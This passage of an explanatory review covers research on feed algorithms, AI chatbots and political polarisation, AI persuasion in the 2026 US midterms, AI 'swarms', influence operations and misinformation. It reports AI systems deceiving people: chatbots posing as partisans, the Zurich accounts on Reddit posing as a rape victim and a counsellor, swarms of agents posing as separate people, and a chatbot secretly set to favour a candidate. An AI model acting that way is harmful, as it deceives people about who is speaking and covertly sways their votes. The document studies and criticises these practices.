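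The experiment shows how hostile posts affect readers, but it doesn't show that X's algorithm favours such posts. In an exploratory analysis, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than milder ones. An algorithm that optimises for engagement might therefore show people more political posts without favouring the hostile ones.

### X's own algorithm

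In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm as X had built it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks.

Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right:

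| Outcome | Change after switching the algorithm on, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 |
| Has a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | −7.4 |

Affective polarisation did not detectably change. Switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect on political attitudes among people who had been using it.

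The accounts that people followed may explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off did not. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they switched back to the chronological feed. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

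Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, which is that people who had been using the chronological feed may react differently to what they read. Only 24% of participants had been using it, and they had to choose it deliberately.

Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the movement, while Democrats hardly changed, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly. If it is right, the algorithm moved the two parties' supporters further apart on policy (issue polarisation) without making them dislike each other more (affective polarisation).

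### Why Meta's experiments found so little

These findings seem to conflict with two large experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users of both platforms a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed some Facebook users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Neither change had a significant effect on polarisation.

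The work on X suggests one reason why Guess and colleagues found no effect. They switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years, and doing the same on X had no effect either. Switching it off can't undo what the algorithm has already done, including its influence on whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues point out that political polarisation did fall in a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether.

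The chronological feed also changed several things at once. On Facebook, it showed fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends, which might have made people less hostile. But it also showed more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which might have made them more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts and could detect a small effect with far fewer participants.

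Meta was also changing its algorithm while the researchers studied it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, describe 63 emergency changes Meta made around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. The control group in the chronological experiment therefore saw less news from these sources than Facebook users normally would. This matters most for the experiment's findings about false news, and we don't know whether it hid an effect on polarisation.

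All of these experiments also changed the platform only for their participants. If X hid hostile posts from everyone, politicians might write fewer of them, and no experiment on a few thousand users can measure that effect.

### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms meant to make feeds less divisive. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension applied them to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans, except those in a control group. One of the algorithms moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. A third looked for posts that break stereotypes, such as a liberal politician taking a conservative position.

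On average, the five algorithms narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. People felt slightly warmer towards their opponents and slightly cooler towards their allies. The algorithms had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. A small fall in dislike is therefore weak evidence that a feed has made violence less likely.

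With the altered feeds, people spent about 19 seconds more per day on X and 22 seconds less on Facebook. They also reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the added news and the posts that broke stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people read social media on their phones, so Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm.

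### Chatbots that pose as partisans

A chatbot can change people's view of the other party by playing a supporter of that party. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to each choose an issue and write down their position. GPT-4.1 then discussed it with them in up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot the participant's own party or the other one, and told it to agree or disagree.

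The table compares three of the four groups with the fourth, whose chatbot claimed to share the participant's party and agreed with the participant. Affective polarisation is warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other, each measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot's party and stance | Affective polarisation | Satisfaction, on a 5-point scale | Willingness to have such discussions again, on a 5-point scale |
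|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Kim and colleagues propose that a conversation reduces polarisation when it breaks the expected link between party and opinion. Suppose a Democrat wants stricter gun laws and assumes that Republicans don't. If a "Republican" chatbot agrees with her, she has less reason to infer people's views from their party, and she may warm to Republicans. If a "Democratic" chatbot disagrees with her, she may feel less close to her own party. Consistent with this, talking to an opponent who agreed mainly made people warmer towards the other party, while talking to an ally who disagreed mainly made them cooler towards their own.

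The effect in the last row fits the theory less well, since people expect an opponent to disagree. But it disappeared when the team looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and it may have come partly from the chatbot's instructions to stay civil. Among Republicans, only the agreeing opponent had a statistically significant effect.

People's own positions did not detectably change, but they came to see the parties as closer together, by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale when an opponent agreed with them. Hostility can therefore be reduced without persuading anyone about the issue. A study that measured only policy opinions would miss this effect.

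The five-point fall is measured against a comparison group who had just talked with an ally who agreed with them. That conversation may have made them more partisan, which would explain part of the difference. When the team surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, the differences in affective polarisation had gone.

Using such a chatbot outside an experiment could also deceive people about their opponents. Americans often overestimate how extreme their opponents are, so meeting a moderate one can correct that mistake. But a chatbot told to agree with every user will sometimes portray a Republican or Democrat whose views hardly any real one holds. Reducing hostility this way would be manipulation, even if the result is welcome.

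### Arguing with a machine

A less deceptive method is to have people debate a chatbot that openly takes the other side. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 Americans to argue about subjects such as postal voting. Some defended their own view and others had to argue against it. Most argued with a chatbot that either debated to win or discussed the matter cooperatively, while 58 wrote an essay alone.

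When people debated a chatbot, defending their own view initially narrowed the gap between their feelings about the two sides by 0.21 standard deviations more than arguing against it did. It also moved their opinions further towards the other side. The chatbot supplied the opposing arguments, and may have done so better than they could have themselves. Debate teachers often take the other approach, making students argue the side they reject in the hope that they will come to understand it.

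The chatbot's tone mattered only for people arguing against their own view, who became less polarised after a cooperative discussion than after a debate. Two weeks later, they also scored slightly higher on a measure of seeing other people's viewpoints, but this came from an exploratory analysis. Overall, the chatbot conversations did not reduce polarisation significantly more than essays did, though with only 58 essay writers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. People who defended their own view against the chatbot ended up supporting democratic norms less than those who defended it in an essay.

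Practising with a chatbot may change how people behave towards each other afterwards. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 participants prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or gave both sides. Participants whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more during the discussion, though they trusted the chatbot less. Those whose chatbot supported them used more agreeable language with their human partner. Rathje and colleagues found that an agreeing chatbot can make people's attitudes more extreme, but in this small experiment it did not make them ruder.

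### AI as a mediator

In all of these conversations, the AI spoke for one side or the other. It can also help people on both sides to write a statement together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in five steps:

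1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the best-placed drafts.
5. Members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

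The fourth step can find a compromise even if few people rank it first. In an invented group of five, two members want a voting age of 16, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to try 16 in local elections first. If the other four all rank the trial second, it beats each alternative head-to-head by three votes to two.

Experiments on AI mediation involved 5,734 people in Britain. More than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). This is a modest lead over the 50% expected by chance, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while people took minutes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups were less divided on the issue afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while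 the revised ones gave minority views more weight than that.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants never talk to each other. They write alone, rate statements alone and leave the rest to the machine. If people come to respect opponents by dealing with them directly, a system that removes this contact could produce agreement on a statement without reducing their dislike of each other. The designers also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the results may not apply to the angriest disputes.

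Another objection is to treating agreement as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The goal also raises a practical worry. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a later system in which AI agents represent people and rank one another's statements, and it acknowledges that this method can favour bland statements to which nobody objects. In the example above, a promise to "listen to young people" might beat all three proposals without settling anything.

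*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. The experiment tests using AI to learn about a topic separately from using it to combine people's views, so it could show whether one is useful without the other.

### Towards the centre, or towards the chatbot?

Most people ask chatbots ordinary questions rather than asking them to pose as a Republican or mediate a dispute. Some optimists hope that the answers will draw users towards the political centre or towards expert opinion.

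The evidence that AI can bring political opponents closer together is indirect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot narrowed disagreement, but mostly on tasks unrelated to politics. The models that debunked conspiracy theories were following researchers' instructions. On political issues, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes. It is therefore reasonable to hope that AI will reduce disagreement about facts, but there is little evidence that it will do so for disputes about values.

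If chatbots do shift people's political views, their own political lean matters. Researchers usually measure this lean by giving a model a questionnaire written for people, and models have often scored to the left of the average American. But a model forced to tick "agree" or "disagree" may answer differently than it would in conversation, and small changes in wording can alter the result. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control will probably get several paragraphs, and the facts in them may influence her more than its questionnaire score would suggest.

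A chatbot's political lean also does not necessarily polarise its users. Suppose a chatbot moves each user's opinion a fraction *k* of the way towards its own position *T*, so someone at *x* ends up at *x* + *k*(*T* − *x*). If two parties start *d* points apart and both use this chatbot, they end up (1 − *k*)*d* apart. The gap shrinks wherever *T* is, even if the chatbot is more extreme than either party.

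The result depends on who listens. Here are two parties' average ratings of nuclear power from 0 to 100, with *k* = 0.1:

| Who uses which chatbot | First party | Second party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses one | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Both use one whose position is 80 | 75.5 | 48.5 | 27 |
| Only the first party uses it | 75.5 | 45 | 30.5 |
| The first party uses one at 90, the second uses one at 20 | 76.5 | 42.5 | 34 |

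The case in the third row could occur if one party decides that a chatbot is biased against it, since people are harder to persuade when they suspect a model of bias. A company could then increase polarisation even with a fairly moderate chatbot, because only one side would trust it. X's algorithm may have had a similar effect in 2023, if it did move only Republicans and independents.

The last row applies only if people choose chatbots that match their politics, as many already do with newspapers. Kim and colleagues assigned the chatbots, so their experiment can't show how often people would do this, but it suggests what might attract them. Participants liked the ally who agreed with them best. Compared with that ally, an opponent who agreed lowered satisfaction much less than an ally who disagreed. Yet people were more reluctant to repeat the conversation with the agreeing opponent, so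 the party label may put them off even when they enjoyed the chat.

Polarisation of this kind may not require separate products. A chatbot that remembers its users could give answers near 90 to the first party's supporters and near 20 to the second party's, because models become more agreeable when a profile of the user is placed before a question. A questionnaire given to the model without a profile wouldn't reveal this. Researchers would have to ask the same questions from the accounts of real Democrats and Republicans and compare the answers.

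## Has AI persuasion changed elections or public opinion outside the laboratory?

By December 2026 nobody had shown that AI persuasion had decided an election or shifted a country's opinion. Campaigns in that year's American midterms spent heavily on AI-made advertisements and tried chatbots that text voters, but few voters seem to have texted back, judging by the published figures. These figures are too crude to rule out a small effect, which could decide a close race.

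### Advertisements and text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns spent so little in 2024, at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the 2026 ads. Experts had warned before the 2024 vote that AI would make candidates appear to say things they hadn't said, and 16 states passed laws on AI in campaigns, according to PolitiFact, but the fakes they feared did not decide that election.

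Most of the 2026 spending on AI political ads came late in the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted $19.7 million by the end of May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026), just under $80 million across 164 ads by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), and $137 million by mid-October (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026). The project finds these ads through news stories, AI disclaimers and its staff's judgement that footage looks artificial, so it misses ads that look natural and carry no label. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

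Even $187 million is a modest part of American campaign spending. In the two weeks to 11 October, the two sides together spent $463 million on advertising in Senate races alone.

An AI-made ad also reaches voters in the same way as a filmed one. If a campaign would otherwise have aired a filmed ad in the same slot, using AI changed the result only if one ad was more effective than the other, and the AI ad may have been the less effective one. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, describes research in which consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that AI campaign ads can backfire. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters tested conversation, so these ads provide little evidence about whether AI's skill in conversation works outside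 the laboratory.

Text messages are a closer match. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, describes himself as "pretty against AI" but let chatbots text voters for his campaign, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Campaigns give the chatbot approved material, and it can hold thousands of conversations a day. A Republican strategist says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes the first text and the AI takes over when the voter replies.

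Few voters do reply:

| Who reported the figure | Share of voters who replied |
|---|---|
| One midterm campaign | 1.7% |
| aKillion and Subtext, for nearly 71,000 texts | 2% |
| aKillion and Subtext, best result | 4.77% |
| Vector Political | 5–10% |

The first figure comes from *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the next two come from CMOtech, and Vector Political gave NPR the last one. All but the first come from companies that sell the service. Vector Political also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one conversation per 100 texts. Both claims can be true if it texted the same people repeatedly, or if many replies were too short to count as conversations.

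In the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, 1,700 replied and 170 to 340 stayed that long. These numbers reflect people's reluctance to answer campaign texts, but they don't measure how persuasive the chatbot was, because people decided whether to reply before it had written anything.

### What the polls can tell us

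Tadepalli argues that the persuasion measured in experiments does not carry over to the real world. If AI campaign messages had changed minds, the party that sent them should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, yet they lost badly, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence that AI persuasion had no effect. Comparing polls with the result can detect only persuasion that came too late for the polls, and the AI ads had been running since at least May. A voter won over by an AI ad in August would have given her new preference to a pollster in October, so her change of mind would not appear as a polling error.

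Polls can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as when pollsters reach too few of one party's voters or misjudge who will turn out. If AI messages had won the Republicans half a point in the last week, and pollsters' mistakes had understated Democratic support by 4.5 points, the polls would still have underestimated Democrats by the same four points.

The result makes a large effect less likely. If AI had given Republicans five extra points at the end, the polls' other errors would have had to total nine points in the Democrats' favour. Tadepalli also notes that campaigns admitted the AI ads were not very effective. It is reasonable to conclude that the ads did not transform the election, but the polls can't rule out that they changed some votes.

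### The arithmetic of reach

To estimate what a texting campaign might achieve, we can multiply its reach by its effect. Let *c* be the share of voters whom the campaign texts, *r* the share of those who reply, and *s* the share of repliers who switch to the campaign's candidate, minus the share who switch away. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them moves by 2*crs*.

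If a campaign texts everyone, 1.7% reply and one in ten of those switches, 0.17% of voters change their vote and the margin moves by 0.34 percentage points. Other assumptions give these shifts:

| Share who reply | Margin shift if 1 in 50 repliers switches | Margin shift if 1 in 10 repliers switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.07 points | 0.34 points |
| 5% | 0.20 points | 1.00 point |
| 10% | 0.40 points | 2.00 points |

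One in 50 is closer to what Lin and colleagues found when chatbots argued for Harris or Trump. One in ten is an optimistic estimate even for a less familiar race, especially if most people who reply already support the candidate. Texting only half of the voters would halve every figure in the table.

In a district with 300,000 voters, a shift of 0.34 percentage points is 1,020 votes, and a shift of 0.07 points is about 200. Very few races are that close. But a party that runs the same system in hundreds of districts might win one or two extra seats. If control of a legislature depends on those seats, the effect on government could be large even though very few voters changed their minds.

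A campaign can also use the conversations to get its own supporters to vote. Each extra voter moves the margin by one vote, rather than the two gained when someone switches sides. If one in ten people who reply votes instead of staying at home, the margin shifts by 0.17 points. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that texting can still raise turnout, though campaigns have overused it.

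### Faking agreement

Making an opinion look popular may persuade people even if they never reply to the persuader. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of "swarms", groups of AI agents that pose as separate people on social media and work towards a shared goal. Each agent would keep its own identity and memory, write in its own style and adapt to the responses it gets, with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time.

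The fear is that swarms would create a "synthetic consensus", in which a view seems to be held by many unconnected people. People often judge an opinion by how many of their peers hold it, which is sensible when those peers formed their views independently. Suppose a woman thinks a new housing scheme has a 50% chance of causing flooding, and each of her neighbours is right about such things 60% of the time. If ten of them independently say online that it will, she should be 98% sure (odds of 1.5¹⁰ to 1). If one person controls all ten accounts, she has at best one opinion, which should make her 60% sure, and she has learned nothing if that person is lying.

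She might also change her behaviour without changing her mind. Someone who supports the scheme may keep quiet if she believes the whole town opposes it. In Granovetter's model of riots, fake participants could similarly draw in real ones. The accounts can influence even a reader who skims the comments, because she can still see which side has more.

Schroeder and colleagues distinguish what has happened from what they expect. They cite laboratory evidence that language models can change deep-seated beliefs, and deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles appear to be meant mainly for the software that collects text for training language models.

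The article describes the expected harms from swarms as "conditional claims that may materialize". These harms include the false appearance of majority support, sustained harassment that drives critics out of public life, and enough doubt about courts and election officials to make a postponed vote seem acceptable. The article doesn't measure a swarm's effect on real opinion.

Its main historical example, Russia's Internet Research Agency, gives reason for doubt. During the 2016 American election, the agency used people to run fake Twitter accounts. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human staff. But more posts would not have helped if the same 1% of users had seen them. To do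 better, swarms would have to reach communities that the Russian accounts did not. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to be good at this because it can map social networks and tailor messages to each group, but this is still a forecast.

Several trends could also limit the damage. People who suspect that a platform is full of bots may rely more on professional news outlets or move to small private groups. Platforms lose money if users leave, so they have a reason to act against fake accounts, though Schroeder and colleagues expect them to keep these accounts at a tolerable level rather than eliminate them.

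### Influence operations that researchers have measured

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

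Tadepalli thinks the later operations have been just as ineffective, but the scores come only from that first report, and models have improved greatly since 2024. The reports also cover only operations that the company caught, so they would not include one that passed for genuine public opinion or ran on a freely downloadable model.

The best recent measurement concerns a Russian campaign that researchers call Storm-1516. It invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including that he had bought a villa in Egypt and that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. The campaign placed each story online and used social media influencers to pass it to people inclined to believe it, some of whom then repeated it.

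In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University describe tracking 11 of these stories with colleagues over a year and a half. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before that story appeared, so the researchers could count posts on X containing both words as a share of all posts about Zelenskyy. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of the conversation about him in the week after it came out.

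That is a large share for a fabricated story, but it doesn't measure how many people believed it, because a keyword count includes posts that mock or debunk the claim. Influencers also did much of the spreading, so the share doesn't isolate AI's contribution.

Linvill argues that the Russians mainly want to change what people talk about, and that this can be as powerful as changing what they think. An official who sees the stories everywhere may conclude that the public cares about Zelenskyy's spending, and vote on aid to Ukraine accordingly. If so, Tadepalli is looking for the wrong evidence of success, since such an operation could work without changing how people answer opinion polls.

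Companies and lobbyists may have similar aims. According to Tadepalli, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts that opposed export controls and argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind. This doubt may be justified for ordinary readers, who have little reason to trust an unknown account, but nobody seems to have measured whether the posts affected the much smaller number of people who work on export policy.

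### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts were better at changing minds than 98% of the forum's users, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought. GPT-4o had ranked at only about the 78th percentile in an internal OpenAI test, in which contractors rated arguments like those on the forum.

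The AI accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People on the forum had agreed to argue with strangers, but nobody asked them whether they would take part in an experiment. Someone who had been abused might have confided in the "counsellor". The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash.

Linch condemns the experiment but considers it more realistic than the approved ones, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. The point about lying is fair, but the setting was still unusually favourable to persuasion, since everyone who posted there had asked to hear the other side and was ready to read long replies.

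The lies also make the result harder to interpret. If an account posing as a rape victim changes someone's mind about sentencing, the invented experience may have been more persuasive than the argument, and a person who told the same lie might have been equally persuasive. And a ranking does not measure how often the accounts succeeded, because an account can beat 98% of the forum's users and still fail most of the time if most users rarely change anyone's mind.

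### Why the laboratory and the world might differ

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), and thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention. Experiments skip that step because the volunteers have already agreed to talk to the chatbot. Tadepalli makes a similar argument.

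The reply rates to campaign texts support this view, and so do cost estimates. Simon cites work by Chen and colleagues, who estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This would save a campaign a quarter to a half. If persuasion were the expensive part, the saving should be much greater, because AI writes messages for almost nothing.

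Cheap messages may even make it harder to get voters' attention. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed" by them. If AI lets every campaign hold unlimited conversations, voters will probably get more texts and answer a smaller share of them.

Distrust is another possible reason, since many Americans dislike AI and some will stop reading when they recognise it. But voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI that was meant to persuade them, and their views still shifted. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that a fake video of a politician behaving badly can leave viewers with negative feelings even if they know it is fake. Distrust may therefore be more effective at keeping people from talking to an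 AI than at stopping it from persuading them once they do.

Voters also hear from the other side. In the two weeks to 11 October, stations broadcast 146,000 ads for Republican Senate candidates and 122,000 for Democratic ones. Someone whom a chatbot has moved by three points in the afternoon may see several opposing ads that evening. Competition from non-AI messages might explain the midterm result, but competition between AI systems can't, because nearly all the AI ads came from one side.

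Campaigns have also been slow to adopt the tools that did well in experiments. Convos, which sells AI texting, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026, but had about half that many when NPR spoke to it. In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 57% of American political consultants used AI daily, but most still used it for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research.

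Some of these uses could influence an election without voters talking to an AI. Republican campaigns have used simulated voters to predict how people will react to events, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). If this helps a candidate choose a slogan that wins more votes, AI will have affected the election in a way that experiments with chatbots would not detect.

Finally, AI persuasion may have had a small effect that went undetected. Suppose researchers text one randomly chosen group of voters but not another, and the texts shift the margin by 0.34 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift with a simple comparison, the researchers would need to know the votes of about 1.4 million people in each group.

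A campaign could test the persuasive chatbot more cheaply by texting everyone and randomly connecting those who reply to either that chatbot or one that discusses something neutral. If one in ten repliers switches, the campaign would need about 390 repliers in each group, which would take about 46,000 texts at a 1.7% reply rate. If one in 50 switches, it would need almost 1.2 million texts. The repliers would also have to say afterwards how they voted. Campaigns have little reason to publish a good result. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that some clients keep quiet about AI texting because they don't want to share their "secret sauce".

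These explanations lead to different predictions. If attention is the main obstacle, the few people who reply should change their views about as much as volunteers in experiments do. If competition from other messages matters most, AI should have more influence on obscure ballot measures, where voters hear little else. If campaigns are slow to adopt AI, the effects should grow by the 2028 election. We can't tell from the midterm figures which explanation is right, and several may be.

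Linch defines persuasion broadly, including capturing attention, building relationships and creating new ideologies, and concludes that current AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at it. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small impact on the world than to experiments, but says experiments may understate what the newest models can do because ethics rules limit what researchers can try.

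This is a sensible way to judge AI's overall ability to persuade, but a less convincing way to judge its skill in argument, because a system's impact also depends on how many people use it and for what. Tadepalli treats the weak results as a sign that experiments mislead us about the real world. The results could equally mean that the experiments accurately show what happens in a conversation, but campaigns have not found a way to start enough conversations.

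### Chatbots that voters choose to consult

Getting voters' attention is not a problem when they start the conversation with a chatbot themselves. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AP-NORC's figure was 21%, but it also counted people who only planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Even the lower figure is almost five times the reply rate of the campaign that Tadepalli describes.

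If 8% of voters consulted a chatbot and a net 2% of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 0.32 points. A campaign would gain slightly more by texting every voter and converting one in ten of those who replied.

But most people do not ask chatbots for political guidance. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler examined messages to Grok and ChatGPT and found that 5–18% were political, depending on the dataset. Users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than they asked whom to vote for. Chatbots that are not set up to persuade may also have little effect, as Rathje and colleagues found with standard models. Shifts in opposite directions would also largely cancel out in the vote count.

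Even a neutral chatbot could influence voters who know little, because those who learn they were wrong about a party's policy may change their vote. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues, in which nearly 2,900 young voters without a party discussed their priorities with a chatbot that explained where the parties stood. Sevi reports large effects on what the voters knew.

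Campaigns have noticed that chatbots' descriptions of candidates matter. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that supports new candidates, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic message than of the Democrats'. The study suggested that models reproduce a party's message more faithfully when the party repeats it consistently in campaign material, the official record and the press.

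One case study goes further and links chatbots to Tom Steyer's defeat in California's primary for governor. Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money and finished third, just short of a place in the general election. According to Stocktonia, the study identified unflattering chatbot answers as a contributing factor. These answers may have lost him votes, but according to the NOTUS article, chatbots mostly cite news coverage, so voters could have read the same criticism in a newspaper without using a chatbot. Nobody knows how Steyer would have done if the answers had been more favourable.

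The closest match to the laboratory experiments would be a company that set its own popular chatbot to favour a candidate. The company would not have to pay for people's attention, because users already trust the chatbot enough to bring it their questions. The rival candidate could not respond to arguments made in private chats.

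## Has AI-made misinformation caused unrest or violence?

By December 2026 nobody had shown that AI-made misinformation had caused a riot. Fabricated pictures and videos have accompanied several riots, but in France in October 2026 the best-known fake spread only after the violence had started. The strongest candidate for a fake contributing to unrest is in Indonesia, where a deepfake (realistic AI-made or AI-altered footage of a real person) of the finance minister circulated for almost two weeks before looters ransacked her house.

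### What would count as proof

Suppose a fake video of police officers beating a boy spreads through a town, and people there then riot. To show that the video helped cause the riot, researchers would have to establish that it came first, that the rioters had seen it or heard about it, and that people or places with more exposure to it rioted more.

The fact that rioters saw the video is weak evidence that it led them to riot. If 30% of the town's young people watched it, about 30% of the young rioters would have watched it even if it had no influence on them.

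Comparing viewers with everyone else can also mislead, because angry people may seek out angry videos. Suppose half the town is angry and half is calm. Whatever they watch, 10% of the angry half and 1% of the calm half will riot. If 80% of the angry people and 20% of the calm people watch the video, 8.2% of viewers will riot, compared with 2.8% of non-viewers. Viewers are almost three times as likely to riot, even though the video caused none of the rioting.

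Random assignment would solve this problem, but no ethics board would approve an experiment designed to cause riots. Researchers instead study cases where chance exposes some people to a message and not others, such as when a hill blocks a radio signal. To blame AI in particular, they would also have to show that misinformation made without it, such as an old clip with a false caption, would not have provoked the same crowd.

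### Radio in Rwanda, Facebook in Germany

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the popular radio station RTLM urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated the effect by comparing otherwise similar villages whose reception differed because hills blocked the signal to some of them. In villages with better reception, courts later prosecuted more people for taking part in the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station. Militia violence also rose in neighbouring villages, and this spillover was larger than the direct effect.

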